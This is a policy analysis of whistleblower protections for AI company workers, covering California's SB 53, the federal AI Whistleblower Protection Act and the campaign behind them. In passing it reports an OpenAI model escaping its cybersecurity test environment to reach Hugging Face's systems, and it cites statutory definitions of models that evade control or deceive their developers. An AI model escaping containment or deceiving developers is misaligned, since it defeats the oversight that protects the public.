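# Whistleblower protections for AI company employees as common ground between AI safety, open-source and civil-liberties groups

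## What does a whistleblower law protect, and why did AI workers ask for one?

A whistleblower law forbids employers to punish workers for reporting certain dangers or violations to certain recipients. Since 2024, lawmakers in California and in Congress have tried to write such rules for people who work at companies building advanced artificial intelligence (AI). California adopted some in 2025 as part of SB 53, a statute on the most powerful AI models. In Congress, members of both parties introduced a bill called the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025.

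Most proposals to regulate AI divide the people who follow the subject. In 2024 they fought over SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that September. Protection for whistleblowers drew much less opposition. *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, from the research institute LawAI, notes that some prominent opponents of SB 1047 had approved of the draft of SB 53, a less strict bill that included whistleblower protections.

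AI safety groups want governments to guard against catastrophic harm from the most capable AI systems. Open-source developers publish software, and increasingly AI models, for others to use and alter. Many fear rules that would hold them responsible for what other people do with their work. Digital-rights groups, such as the Electronic Frontier Foundation and the Center for Democracy and Technology, defend civil liberties in technology.

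Much of the disagreement between the safety groups and the open-source developers concerns open-weight models. A model's weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how it responds to any input. When a developer releases the weights, anyone can download, run and modify the model, and the developer cannot withdraw the copies. A company with a closed model keeps the weights on its own servers and sells access. An open-weight model may not be fully open source, because the developer may still withhold the training data and code.

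### The parts of a whistleblower law

The standard case is an employee who sees her employer breaking the law, tells the authorities and loses her job for it. Real cases differ from this one in several ways, and whether the worker has a claim depends on how the statute treats each difference. Section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code and section 740 of New York's Labor Law show the range of approaches. California's law matters most for AI because most of the companies building frontier models (the most capable ones) have their headquarters there.

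Whistleblower laws differ in whom they protect. California's section 1102.5 covers employees of any employer, public or private. Section 740 of New York's law, published by the State Senate as *Retaliatory action by employers; prohibition*, extends to former employees and to independent contractors who are not themselves employers. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that AI companies often hire contractors to evaluate models for safety or to attack them in search of weaknesses. Section 1102.5 does not cover those contractors.

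Whistleblower laws also differ in what they allow an employee to report. California's law, as published by FindLaw, protects an employee who discloses a violation of a state or federal statute, or of a local, state or federal rule, or who complains about unsafe conditions in their own workplace. New York goes further and protects reports of any practice that poses "a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety", whether or not it breaks a law. The argument over AI whistleblowers is mostly about whether to protect reports of this last kind.

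Protection also depends on who receives the report. California protects reports to a government agency, a supervisor, or a colleague with the power to investigate or correct the problem. New York protects reports to supervisors and public bodies, but a worker must usually alert a supervisor and allow time for a correction before going to a public body. She may skip that step if, for example, the danger is imminent and serious or she reasonably expects the company to destroy evidence. Neither section protects a report to a newspaper. The House Office of the Whistleblower Ombuds advises members of the House of Representatives on such laws. Its checklist, *Best Practice Whistleblower Law Standards*, favours protecting public disclosures too, unless the information is classified or a statute forbids its release.

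There is a decent reason to have narrower channels for protected disclosures in AI. LawAI's lawyers argue that if a law protected every disclosure about a frontier model, a company could obtain a rival's weights by hiring away one employee with access to them. Such a law could also shield someone who published instructions for reproducing a dangerous capability. California addresses the commercial concern in section 1102.5, which does not apply to an employer's action against a worker who breaches the confidentiality of trade secrets.

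In both states, a worker who reports conduct she reasonably believes is unlawful is protected even if she is mistaken. The same is generally true under the federal whistleblower laws that the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) enforces.

The burden of proof decides many cases, since few employers give a worker's report as the reason for firing her. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes how OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, dismissed a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said it dismissed her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies, and not for her objections. An outsider cannot tell who is right, so the outcome of such a dispute depends heavily on which side has to prove the reason for the dismissal.

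Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1102.6* sets out California's two-step test for retaliation claims. The worker must first show that her report was, more likely than not, a contributing factor in the employer's action against her. The employer must then show, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have taken the same action for legitimate reasons even if she had not made the report. So a company that fires a researcher partly for a report and partly for missed deadlines must prove that it would have fired her for the deadlines alone. The state's Supreme Court confirmed in 2022 that this test governs section 1102.5 claims. According to Seyfarth's *Cal-Peculiarities 2025 Edition* (2025), the ruling makes such claims harder for employers to defend. New York's section is less favourable to workers, because it gives the employer a defence if the action was based on other grounds and does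 not require clear and convincing evidence.

A California employer that loses a retaliation case may have to restore the worker's job and benefits and pay lost wages and a civil penalty, according to the California Labor Commissioner's Office's *Whistleblowers Are Protected*. The penalty goes to the worker and is capped at $10,000 per violation, and the court may add attorney's fees. New York has the same cap but allows punitive damages for wilful retaliation. Its courts can also charge the employer's legal fees to a worker whose suit had no basis, which probably deters some workers from suing. Neither section offers a reward for the information itself. A few federal programmes do, and the one at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the financial markets, had paid out more than $2.2 billion according to *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025).

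These protections do little if a worker can sign them away, so the House office's checklist includes a ban on waivers in any agreement or condition of employment. California's section forbids employers from adopting a "rule, regulation, or policy" that blocks protected reports. LawAI's lawyers thought the same words in the early draft of SB 53 probably would not cover a nondisclosure agreement with an individual employee.

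### Dangers that break no law

Federal law does not fill the gaps in California's law. Congress has protected whistleblowers industry by industry, usually when they report violations of their own industry's rules. OSHA enforces more than 20 such laws, in industries including airlines, railroads, pipelines, nuclear plants, food and securities. The House Office of the Whistleblower Ombuds' *Gaps and Disparities in Whistleblower Law* gives technology workers as its example of people without a dedicated statute. They can use a general law where it applies, such as the Occupational Safety and Health Act for workplace hazards or the Sarbanes-Oxley Act for corporate fraud. They have 30 days to file a claim under the workplace safety law.

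The phrase "substantial and specific danger" appears in the federal Whistleblower Protection Act, but that act is for government employees, as Balser (2024) explains in *The Whistleblower Protection Act (WPA)*. Railroad workers have their own protection for reporting hazardous safety conditions, but neither protection covers engineers at AI companies.

Most states protect only reports of legal violations, according to Sayidali and colleagues, who name New York as the exception. Illinois is another exception. LawAI's lawyers quote a statute there that protects an employee who believes in good faith that the employer's activity poses a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. Before SB 53, a researcher in a company's New York office could have had a broader right to report than a colleague doing the same work in San Francisco.

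Bullock and Arnold give a hypothetical example of a disclosure that the law may not protect. A company trains a model that beats its rivals. A routine internal test then shows that, once its safeguards are bypassed with a little effort, the model can plan and carry out cyberattacks that would cause tens of millions of dollars in damage and cripple critical infrastructure. Under pressure to compete, the company adds safeguards that its staff think anyone could get around, misdescribes the test results in public and releases the model. An employee confidentially reports the results to a government agency, and the company fires her.

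Bullock and Arnold argue that it is highly uncertain whether the company has broken a law, and that an employee would know this before deciding whether to speak. They concede that an enterprising prosecutor might successfully bring charges after a disaster, because some American criminal statutes are very broad. The reasonable-belief standard is of limited help to the employee. It protects someone who misjudges whether a rule covers the facts, but she may be unable to name any rule at all. She might sue under the common law, since courts in many states will not let an employer fire someone for a reason that violates a clear public policy, but LawAI's lawyers warn that even an attorney often cannot predict how such a claim will go.

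Her position is worse if the test results are trade secrets. Since 2016, the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act has given immunity to people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to an official or an attorney, but only if they do it to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. Someone who discloses the same documents to warn of a danger that breaks no law doesn't get this immunity, and risks a lawsuit or even prosecution as well as losing her job.

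In 2026 an OpenAI model undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation broke out of its test environment through a previously unknown vulnerability and reached the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Sayidali and colleagues find it unclear whether the law, even with SB 53 in force, would have protected an employee who saw the risk beforehand and told a government body.

### The OpenAI agreements and the Right to Warn letter

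The demand for a new law began with OpenAI's exit agreements. In May 2024, Vox reported that the company was asking departing employees to sign broad nondisclosure and non-disparagement terms. Those who refused could lose their vested equity, the shares they had already earned. The terms had no end date and would have barred criticism of OpenAI even if it was based on public facts.

Daniel Kokotajlo, whom OpenAI had hired to forecast the future of AI, refused to sign. He had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly as its systems approached human ability. The local outlet Gazetteer SF put the equity he was prepared to forfeit at about $1.7 million, while Sayidali and colleagues put it at nearly $2 million. On 18 May Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and would not. He said he had not known of the provision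 and should have. OpenAI apologised and promised to drop the terms from future contracts. But the law had not changed, and OpenAI or any competitor could still propose similar terms.

After the Vox story, Lawrence Lessig, a professor at Harvard Law School, offered Kokotajlo his services for free, and Kokotajlo passed his name to others. By mid-June Lessig represented 15 former OpenAI employees. In his view, vested options count as wages in California, so a company cannot make departing workers sign new terms to keep them. His clients still worried about liability if they spoke. He told Gazetteer SF that he was considering both litigation and legislation. In April 2025 he went to court for 12 former employees. *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk’s lawsuit* (Goldman, 2025) reports that they accused the company of abandoning its nonprofit roots.

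Lessig had earlier represented Frances Haugen, who leaked internal documents from Facebook. He also founded Creative Commons, an organisation that promotes public access to copyrighted work, so he personally connects the AI dissenters to the open-culture movement. But his choice of clients is poor evidence of what open-source developers think, and the clients' complaint was about their freedom to speak, not whether OpenAI published its model weights.

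On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven came from OpenAI, and six signed anonymously, including all four current OpenAI employees. The signatories argued that AI companies hold much private information about the risks of their systems but have only weak duities to share it with governments. Insiders were therefore among the few people who could hold the companies to account, but confidentiality agreements kept them quiet. The signatories wrote that "ordinary whistleblower protections are insufficient because they focus on illegal activity", while many of the risks they feared were not yet regulated. This description was too sweeping for New York's law but accurate for section 1102.5 in California, where most people who build frontier models work.

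The letter did not, strictly, ask for a statute. Its signatories called on companies to commit themselves to four principles:

- no agreements that bar criticism over risks, and no retaliation against critics through their equity;
- a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert body;
- a culture of open criticism, with proper protection for trade secrets;
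- no retaliation against people who make confidential information about risks public after other channels have failed.

The last of these goes further than either state's law because it would protect a worker who went to the press. The signatories accepted that once an adequate anonymous channel existed, staff should use it first.

The members' lawyers, and then politicians, turned the grievance toward legislation. Whistleblowers filed a complaint with the SEC alleging that OpenAI's agreements were illegally restrictive, and described it in a letter to the agency's chairman dated 1 July. Their concern was AI safety and being silenced, but the rule they could use protects reports of securities violations.

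The letter reached Chuck Grassley, a Republican senator from Iowa who has campaigned against restrictive nondisclosure agreements for over a decade. On 1 August Grassley (2024) wrote to Altman to ask whether OpenAI had removed the restrictive provisions, how many requests it had received since 2023 from employees wanting to disclose information to federal authorities, and how many SEC investigations it had faced in that time. A week later two Democrats, Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan, were also pressing the company. The Verge's *Democrats push Sam Altman on OpenAI's safety record* (2024) quoted them saying they wanted to know "whether federal intervention may be necessary".

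After vetoing SB 1047, California Governor Newsom asked a group of academics for advice on governing frontier AI. Their report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), listed whistleblower protections among the key means of making the industry more transparent. Lessig was one of the outside reviewers of the draft. By then, Grassley had introduced the federal bill. He said in published remarks that AI whistleblowers had come to him to "say that things aren't right" (Office of Senator Chuck Grassley, 2025).

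## What do SB 53 and the federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act protect?

Governor Newsom signed California's SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and its whistleblower sections took effect on 1 January 2026. The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act was still a bill in August 2026. In June 2026, according to Sayidali and colleagues, Grassley and the Democratic senator Chris Coons offered nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill.

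SB 53 added sections to California's Labor Code and left section 1102.5 in force. An AI worker in California may therefore have a claim under either, so the table gives each its own column. The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) contains the new sections. The federal column follows the Senate version of the U.S. Congress' *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025).

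| | SB 53 (section 1107.1) | California's general law (section 1102.5) | Federal bill (S. 1792) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persons | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | Any employee | Current and former employees and independent contractors |
| Employers | Frontier developers | Any employer | Anyone engaged in commerce who pays the person for work |
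| Subjects | A specific and substantial danger resulting from a catastrophic risk; violations of SB 53's transparency rules | Violations of state or federal law, including SB 53, and of local rules | Violations of federal law connected with AI; failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger; security lapses that could expose state-of-the-art AI |
| Outside recipients | The Attorney General; a federal authority | Any government or law enforcement agency | Regulators, law enforcement, the Attorney General, Congress |
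| Inside recipients | A person with authority over the employee; another covered employee able to investigate or correct the problem | A person with authority over the employee; any employee able to investigate or correct the problem | A supervisor; anyone the worker reasonably believes can investigate or act |
| Press and public | No protection | No protection | No protection |
| Belief required | Reasonable cause | Reasonable cause | Reasonable belief |
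| Burden of proof | Worker shows the report was a contributing factor; employer needs clear and convincing evidence to rebut | Same | Same |
| Remedies | Injunctions and attorney's fees, plus whatever other state law allows | Reinstatement, lost wages, a penalty of up to $10,000, attorney's fees | Reinstatement, double back pay with interest, compensatory damages, legal costs |
| Waivers | No contract may prevent a protected report; no ban on forced arbitration | No rule or policy may prevent a protected report | No waiver of rights; no forced arbitration |

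SB 53 and the AI Whistleblower Protection Act set nearly identical burdens of proof. They differ more in who may report and in how serious a danger must be before an employee can report it without alleging that anyone broke the law.

### Two tiers of protection in California

Unlike section 1102.5, section 1107.1 lets some employees report a danger even when no law has been broken. This right applies only to covered employees, whose jobs include assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The danger must result from a catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable and material risk that the developer's model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident.

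Even an incident on that scale counts only if the model (1) gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, (2) evades the control of its developer or user, or (3) acts without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.

LawAI points out that under these conditions, a model that threatened hundreds of lives through separate accidents at different times might not pose a catastrophic risk, because the deaths would not arise from one incident. The definition also excludes cyberattacks directed by a human, however much damage they do. The statute further excludes information that is already publicly accessible in much the same form, harm to which the model did not materially contribute, and the lawful activity of the federal government. In *California's New AI Law Misses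 the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* (2025), Princeton researcher Sophie Luskin objects to the last exclusion, citing the atomic tests in Nevada as lawful federal activity that badly harmed people's health.

Bullock and Arnold's hypothetical employee, who reported a model capable of crippling cyberattacks, would still have difficulty qualifying for protection. Damage of tens of millions of dollars is far below the damage threshold, and the attacker would probably be a person using the model as a tool. She would need reasonable cause to believe that the attacks could also run without meaningful oversight and hurt more than 50 people.

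It is unclear how many employees belong to this first tier, and a court may have to decide. One kind of critical safety incident is unauthorised access to a model's weights that leads to a loss of property. LawAI's lawyers reason that anyone who works on information security is in some sense responsible for that risk, so a broad reading could cover a substantial share of a company's staff. A narrow reading might cover only safety team members who work on catastrophic risks.

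Employees who are not covered employees rely on section 1102.5, which protects reports of legal violations and which SB 53 expressly preserves for them. SB 53 also gives them more violations to report, because it turned several voluntary practices into legal duties. A frontier developer now breaks the law if it makes a materially false statement about catastrophic risk from its models, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. It must report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, and must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. A large frontier developer, one with more than $500 million in annual revenue, must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and comply with it.

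So an accountant who has reasonable cause to believe that her company skipped a safety test promised in its framework can report this to a government agency. She does not have to work on safety or estimate how many people might die. This second tier may prove more useful, since comparing a company's conduct with a published document is easier than showing that a danger could hurt more than 50 people.

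The two tiers also cover reports to different recipients. An employee can report a violation to any government agency, including the Office of Emergency Services. That office is not on the list for a covered employee reporting a catastrophic risk without a violation, even though companies send their own incident reports there. "The Attorney General" almost certainly means California's, because the same act requires the Attorney General to send the state legislature an annual summary of covered employees' reports, starting in 2027. Luskin, however, finds it unclear whether the term means the state or federal one. The phrase "a federal authority" is harder to interpret, and both Luskin and LawAI's lawyers doubt that it clearly includes members of Congress.

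Neither tier protects contractors as such or disclosures to the press. Ganz and Koch, in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI*, think a good lawyer could argue that certain contractors count as employees. They worry more about outside organisations that test models before release. Legislators cut protection for these evaluators from the bill at a late stage, and a developer can still use a nondisclosure agreement to stop them from reporting a concern to a regulator, even if they believe mass harm is imminent.

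### Does SB 53 protect a warning before anyone is hurt?

Critics dispute whether SB 53 protects employees who report a danger before it causes harm. This matters because a right to report only disasters that have already happened would be of little use. In December 2025, *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, published by the San Francisco Public Press, compared SB 53 with laws for aviation, motor vehicles and railroads. Its table lists reports made before harm occurs as "Not protected" under SB 53. When the reporter asked Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, about this, he replied, "I think it would be before or after." LawAI's lawyers also read the law as protecting employees who raise concerns before concrete harm occurs.

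Wiener and LawAI have the better reading. Section 1107.1, as FindLaw publishes it, protects a report that a developer's activities "pose a specific and substantial danger" resulting from a catastrophic risk. A risk is something that may still happen, and the section does not require a death or an injury first.

The contrary reading appears to come from the definition of a critical safety incident. Three of the four kinds listed in the statute require actual harm: a theft or alteration of model weights that causes death, injury or property loss; harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised; and a loss of control that causes death or injury. The fourth is a model that deceives its developer to subvert its controls, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. The Public Press treated this list as the list of what an employee may report. But the whistleblower sections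 use it only to identify covered employees, and someone whose job is to prevent such incidents can report before one occurs.

The article does allow an exception for an employee who accurately predicts a catastrophe. But an employee keeps her protection even if her prediction turns out to be wrong, as long as she had reasonable cause to believe in a danger of catastrophic size. Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy, a group that campaigns for transparency and oversight, therefore overstated the test when she told the Public Press that a whistleblower would need "a crystal ball". She does have a point about the threshold, because LawAI's lawyers expect the difficulty of calculating the size of the danger to discourage people from reporting.

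LawAI's analysis can seem to support the Public Press, because LawAI writes that SB 53 does not protect people who warn of the risk of a critical safety incident. That is true of incidents smaller than a catastrophe. An employee who fears that a model will escape control and injure one person has no claim under section 1107.1 for saying so, but she does if she reasonably fears that it will kill a hundred. Reports that a company concealed an incident will also tend to come after harm, because the duty to report most incidents arises only then. But an employee can report a company's false public statement or violation of its safety framework before anyone has been hurt.

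### The internal channel and the remedies

A large frontier developer must give covered employees a reasonable internal process for reporting dangers and violations anonymously. It must update the person who made a report each month on the investigation and the company's response. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any whom the employee has accused.

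SB 53 doesn't define a "reasonable" process for anonymous reporting. LawAI's lawyers worry that a company could have its own legal department run the process, even though that department's duty is to the company. They also note that SB 53 doesn't expressly forbid a company from trying to identify an anonymous whistleblower, who may be easy to find if only a small safety team can use the process.

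An employee may use the channel if she believes in good faith that there is a danger or violation, but protection from retaliation requires reasonable cause, which is a stricter standard. An engineer who honestly suspects a catastrophic risk but has only thin evidence can therefore report it through the channel. If her managers then identify and demote her, she may have no retaliation claim under section 1107.1.

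All frontier developers, whatever their revenue, must inform covered employees of their rights through a notice in the workplace or in writing once a year. Covered employees can also call the Attorney General's whistleblower hotline.

An employee who suffers retaliation can ask a court for an injunction, and the court must grant appropriate relief if there is reasonable cause to believe the company broke the law. When deciding on temporary relief, the court must consider whether the company's conduct would discourage colleagues from reporting. The order stays in force during an appeal, so the employee may be able to keep her job while the case continues. If she wins, the court may award attorney's fees.

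Luskin notes that Section 1107.1 does not mention back pay, compensatory damages or punitive damages, and predicts litigation over what an employee can recover. The section's remedies add to those under other state laws, which may include a common-law claim for wrongful dismissal.

SB 53 also left California's existing $10,000 penalty for retaliation unchanged. LawAI's lawyers treat the penalty as available to whistleblowers under the new law. That reading is reasonably safe for an employee punished for reporting a violation. But section 1102.5, in FindLaw's text, provides the penalty for each violation "of this section", so a covered employee who reported a danger that broke no law, under section 1107.1, may not qualify for it. SB 53's own penalty, of up to $1 million, applies to large frontier developers that breach the transparency rules. Such a developer could owe a hundred times as much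 for lying about a catastrophic risk as the maximum penalty for firing the employee who reported the lie, although she could also sue for her losses.

SB 53's final text is stronger on confidentiality agreements than the draft that LawAI's lawyers criticised. It forbids contracts, as well as rules and policies, that prevent a covered employee from making a protected report. But it would not have given Kokotajlo the freedom he wanted, because a company could still ask departing staff not to criticise it in public, as long as the agreement let them make protected reports. According to the Public Press, the law has no provision on taking back equity. Luskin says it also does not stop a company from requiring employees to take disputes to private arbitration.

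### What the federal bill would protect

The federal bill covers reports of an "AI violation" or an "AI security vulnerability". An AI violation can be a breach of federal law related to the development, deployment or use of AI, or a failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security. The bill sets no minimum number of deaths or amount of damage.

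The AI Whistleblower Protection Act defines an AI security vulnerability as any lapse in security that could let someone, including a foreign entity, acquire state-of-the-art AI by theft or other means. If an engineer discovered that hundreds of people could copy the weights of her company's best model without detection, she could report it immediately, even if nobody had stolen them. Under SB 53, she would also have to connect the lapse to a catastrophic risk or show that it breached the security practices in the company's published framework.

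The bill is narrower than California's law in one respect. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, an analysis from the AI Whistleblower Initiative and the Center for AI Risk Management and Alignment, point out that the first kind of AI violation includes only breaches of federal law. A worker who reported that her company had violated SB 53 would need to show that the facts also fit another part of the federal definition. A company's failure to follow its own safety procedures would often fall outside the bill for a similar reason. Luskin, in *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*, wants Congress to add such failures, citing OpenAI's rushed testing of GPT-4 Omni as an example. SB 53 already covers some of these failures because it requires the largest developers to comply with their published frameworks.

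The federal bill would protect current employees, former workers and independent contractors, and it would apply to employers well beyond the frontier developers. Workers could report to a regulator, a law enforcement agency, the Attorney General, or any member or committee of Congress. They could also report to a supervisor or to a colleague with the power to deal with the problem, but would not have to do that first.

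A worker who suffered retaliation would first file a complaint with the Labor Department. The bill borrows this procedure from a 2000 aviation law, the *Wendell H. Ford Aviation Investment and Reform Act for the 21st Century* (text reproduced by OSHA). The department has 60 days to investigate. If it finds reasonable cause to believe the complaint, it issues a preliminary order that can reinstate the worker. Both sides then have 30 days to object and request a hearing, but an objection does not suspend reinstatement. After the hearing, the department has 120 days to issue a final order.

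These periods add up to 210 days, not counting the hearing itself. The federal bill lets a worker take her case to federal court if the department has not reached a final decision within 180 days and she has not caused the delay in bad faith. Either side may request a jury. If each stage of a contested case took the full time allowed, she could therefore go to court.

But she might lose her claim by waiting too long to file. Gitau and colleagues describe the bill's time limit as six years from the retaliation, or three years from the discovery of the relevant facts, with a maximum of ten. In the bill's text, those limits apply to lawsuits, and a worker can sue only after filing a complaint with the Labor Department. The bill adopts the procedures of the aviation law, which allows 90 days to file that complaint, and does not replace that limit. A worker who missed it might never reach court.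 The 90-day limit is still three times as long as the 30 days allowed under the workplace safety law.

A worker who won her case would get her job back with the seniority she would have had, double her lost pay with interest, and compensation that included her legal costs. After a year out of a job paying $200,000, she would be owed $400,000 in back pay before interest. The bill offers no reward for information. Employers could not use contracts to remove any of these rights, and a worker who had signed an arbitration agreement could still go to the Labor Department or to court.

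It is less clear whether the bill protects workers who disclose trade secrets, and no clause settles the question. The bill protects a "lawful act" of providing information, and the immunity in the Defend Trade Secrets Act covers reports of suspected violations of law. If a worker gave an agency confidential test results about a danger that broke no law, an employer might argue that the worker had not acted lawfully.

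### The objection to "failure to appropriately respond"

The AI bill and the Whistleblower Protection Act for government employees both use the phrase "substantial and specific danger", but the AI bill covers reports of a "failure to appropriately respond" to the danger, rather than of the danger itself. Gitau and colleagues support the bill but want Congress to delete the words "failure to appropriately respond".

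They argue that the words require the worker to show both that a danger existed and that her employer's response was inadequate. The bill does not define an appropriate response, and they say that federal whistleblower law gives the term no settled meaning, so courts could take years to decide what it requires. In the meantime, an employer could point to almost any response, even a cosmetic one, and argue that the worker had reported a danger but no violation, which would leave her without protection.

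The bill reduces the first of these problems by protecting a report of conduct that the worker "reasonably believes" is an AI violation. She would not have to prove that the response to a danger was inadequate, but she would need reasonable grounds for thinking so, and junior staff may not know what their managers have done about it.

Timing is also a problem. If a researcher discovers a dangerous capability in the morning and tells her supervisor that afternoon, the company has had no chance to respond, so it is hard to say that it has failed to. She could argue that the model's existing safeguards were already an inadequate response, but this is a strained way to describe a first warning. If a court rejected the argument, the bill would protect her for complaining later that managers had ignored the danger, but not for first reporting it to them. Deleting the words about failing to respond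 would solve this with little downside, because the danger would still have to be substantial and specific. Gitau and colleagues accept that the drafters may have meant no harm by the wording.

### Other proposed amendments

Gitau and colleagues also propose adding violations of state AI laws to the matters that workers can report under the bill. They would extend its protections to workers who help a colleague make a report and to those who refuse an order they reasonably believe to be unlawful.

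Outside evaluators are harder to protect. A researcher at an independent testing organisation may see evidence that a developer has misrepresented evaluation results. The bill would protect her against her own employer, but the developer does not employ her and may not be paying for the tests. Gitau and colleagues would extend protection to anyone who has access to a non-public AI system, or to safety information about it, under a written agreement. They would also ban retaliation by any organisation that can influence her work through a contract.

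One of the amendments would name equity in the bill, whose double back pay does not expressly include it. Gitau and colleagues cite self-reported figures that put the median pay of engineers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, at about $557,000 a year, with 44 to 57 per cent of it in equity. Courts have not settled whether a worker can recover shares that had not yet vested. In *Shah v. Skillz*, a court held that stock options are not wages, which counts against Lessig's argument that vested options are. Another amendment would let the Labor Department fine a company up to 1 per cent of its worldwide annual revenue for each violation, or up to $50 million for a company with revenue of $5 billion. A third would create criminal penalties for individuals who knowingly retaliate, with up to five years in prison if the worker had disclosed a substantial and specific danger.

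Other amendments would help workers before a case is over. The law would presume that any adverse action within 90 days after a report was retaliation unless the employer showed otherwise. A California statute already does this. Courts could order an employer to keep a worker on during the case. The aviation procedure already partly allows this through the Labor Department's preliminary orders, but only after an investigation. Workers whose visas depend on their employer could receive permission to stay and work in the United States for up to two years, renewable while their complaint was pending.

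The bill makes waivers of its rights unenforceable, but a worker who has signed a broad confidentiality agreement may not know that. Gitau and colleagues therefore propose barring employers from imposing agreements that could reasonably seem to restrict protected reports. They borrow the idea from an SEC rule that prohibits companies from impeding communication with the agency.

Their last amendment would protect some disclosures to the public, which neither SB 53 nor the bill does. A worker could go public if official channels had failed, if she reasonably believed they would be futile or lead to retaliation or concealment of evidence, or if she reasonably believed there was an imminent and serious danger. Classified information would not qualify. The amendment resembles the fourth principle of the Right to Warn letter but adds an exception for emergencies.

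### A danger to 20 people

Suppose a safety researcher at a frontier developer concludes from her tests that a new model could help someone carry out a chemical attack and kill 20 people. The company has followed its published framework and made no false statements, and no law forbids releasing the model. She tells her manager, who decides to release the model anyway. She then reports the results to a government agency, and the company fires her.

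If she works in California, she is almost certainly a covered employee. SB 53 lists expert-level help with a chemical weapon among its kinds of incident, but 20 deaths are too few to count as a catastrophic risk, so section 1107.1 does not protect her report. Section 1102.5 does not protect it either, because she has reported no violation of law. She might bring a common-law claim, but its outcome would be uncertain.

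The threshold counts serious injuries together with deaths, and an attack that killed 20 people could easily injure many more. With 31 serious injuries, the total would be 51, which is enough. The definition also concerns a foreseeable and material risk, which need not be the most likely outcome. Even if 20 deaths were her best estimate, she could argue that she had reasonable cause to fear a catastrophe if there was a material chance of more than 50. Her case would be much stronger if she had written this down before the company fired her.

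The federal bill would probably protect her if Congress passed it. Twenty deaths are a substantial danger, and test results showing how the model could help an attacker should make the danger specific. The company's best defence would be that it had responded appropriately, which would be hard to maintain if it had released the model with no new safeguards. If it had added a filter that she considered useless, the case might depend on whether her opinion of the filter was reasonable. A contractor who had run the same tests would have the same protection.

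If she works in New York, state law already protects her. Section 740, as the New York State Senate publishes it, sets no minimum number of victims, and LawAI's lawyers say it covers significant harm to even one person. She told her manager, who declined to act, so she has met the duty to alert a supervisor first. She would have two years to sue and could ask for a jury.

New York adopted its own frontier AI law, the RAISE Act, in December 2025 but left whistleblower protection to this existing section, the Public Press reported.

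## Who supported and who opposed the protections?

Supporters and opponents of SB 53 were responding to different versions of the bill at different times. It began 2025 as a much shorter bill, with no transparency rules for AI companies. Until September, the month Newsom signed it, the bill let employees in any role report a catastrophic risk, whereas the final version reserves its strongest protection for covered employees.

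The table draws on the analyses that legislative staff wrote of each version for a committee or floor vote. The vote results come from LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). Encode, an AI policy group, appears on some lists under three names, but the table counts it once.

| | Spring 2025 | July 2025 | September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main contents | Whistleblower protections; a public computing project | The same, plus safety transparency, incident reports and audits | The same, without audits and with lighter transparency rules |
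| Employers under the whistleblower clause | Developers that had trained a model with computing power costing at least $100 million | Developers above 10^26 operations with more than $100 million in annual revenue | All frontier developers, whatever their revenue |
| Who could report a danger that broke no law | Employees in any role | Employees in any role; corporate officers; contractors, unpaid advisers and board members who dealt with catastrophic risk | Covered employees only |
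| Deaths or serious injuries required | More than 100 | More than 50 | More than 50 |
| Registered supporters | 16 | 38 | 54 |
| Registered opponents | None | 6 | 9 |
| Votes | Senate 37–0 | Assembly privacy committee 10–0 | Assembly 59–7; Senate 29–8 |

### Spring: a bill with no registered opponents

In April the bill had two parts. One protected whistleblowers, and the other set up a group to plan CalCompute, a public cloud computing cluster for researchers and others who cannot afford the computing power that large companies buy.

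The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis for the 8 April hearing, *SB 53* (2025), lists 16 supporters of the bill. Encode, the Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action sponsored it, which in California means they campaigned for it from outside the legislature. Most of the others worked on AI safety, including Redwood Research and the Center for Human-Compatible AI. The list also includes Oakland Privacy and Porn Free Colorado.

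The sponsors based their case on the gap in section 1102.5, which doesn't cover dangers that don't involve a violation of law. They presented the anonymous internal reporting channel as a modest demand because OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Microsoft already had internal processes.

The committee's staff wrote, "No timely opposition was received by the Committee." The committee approved the bill 13–0 and recommended it for the consent calendar, a list for uncontested bills. On 28 May the Senate passed it 37–0, with three members not voting.

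This Senate vote is the best evidence from California that whistleblower protection meets little resistance when it stands more or less alone. The evidence is weaker than it looks because the senators were also voting for CalCompute, which was popular in its own right. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, chair of the Assembly's privacy committee, praised the whistleblower clause, but she was referring to CalCompute when she later named "the one piece that we should all agree on".

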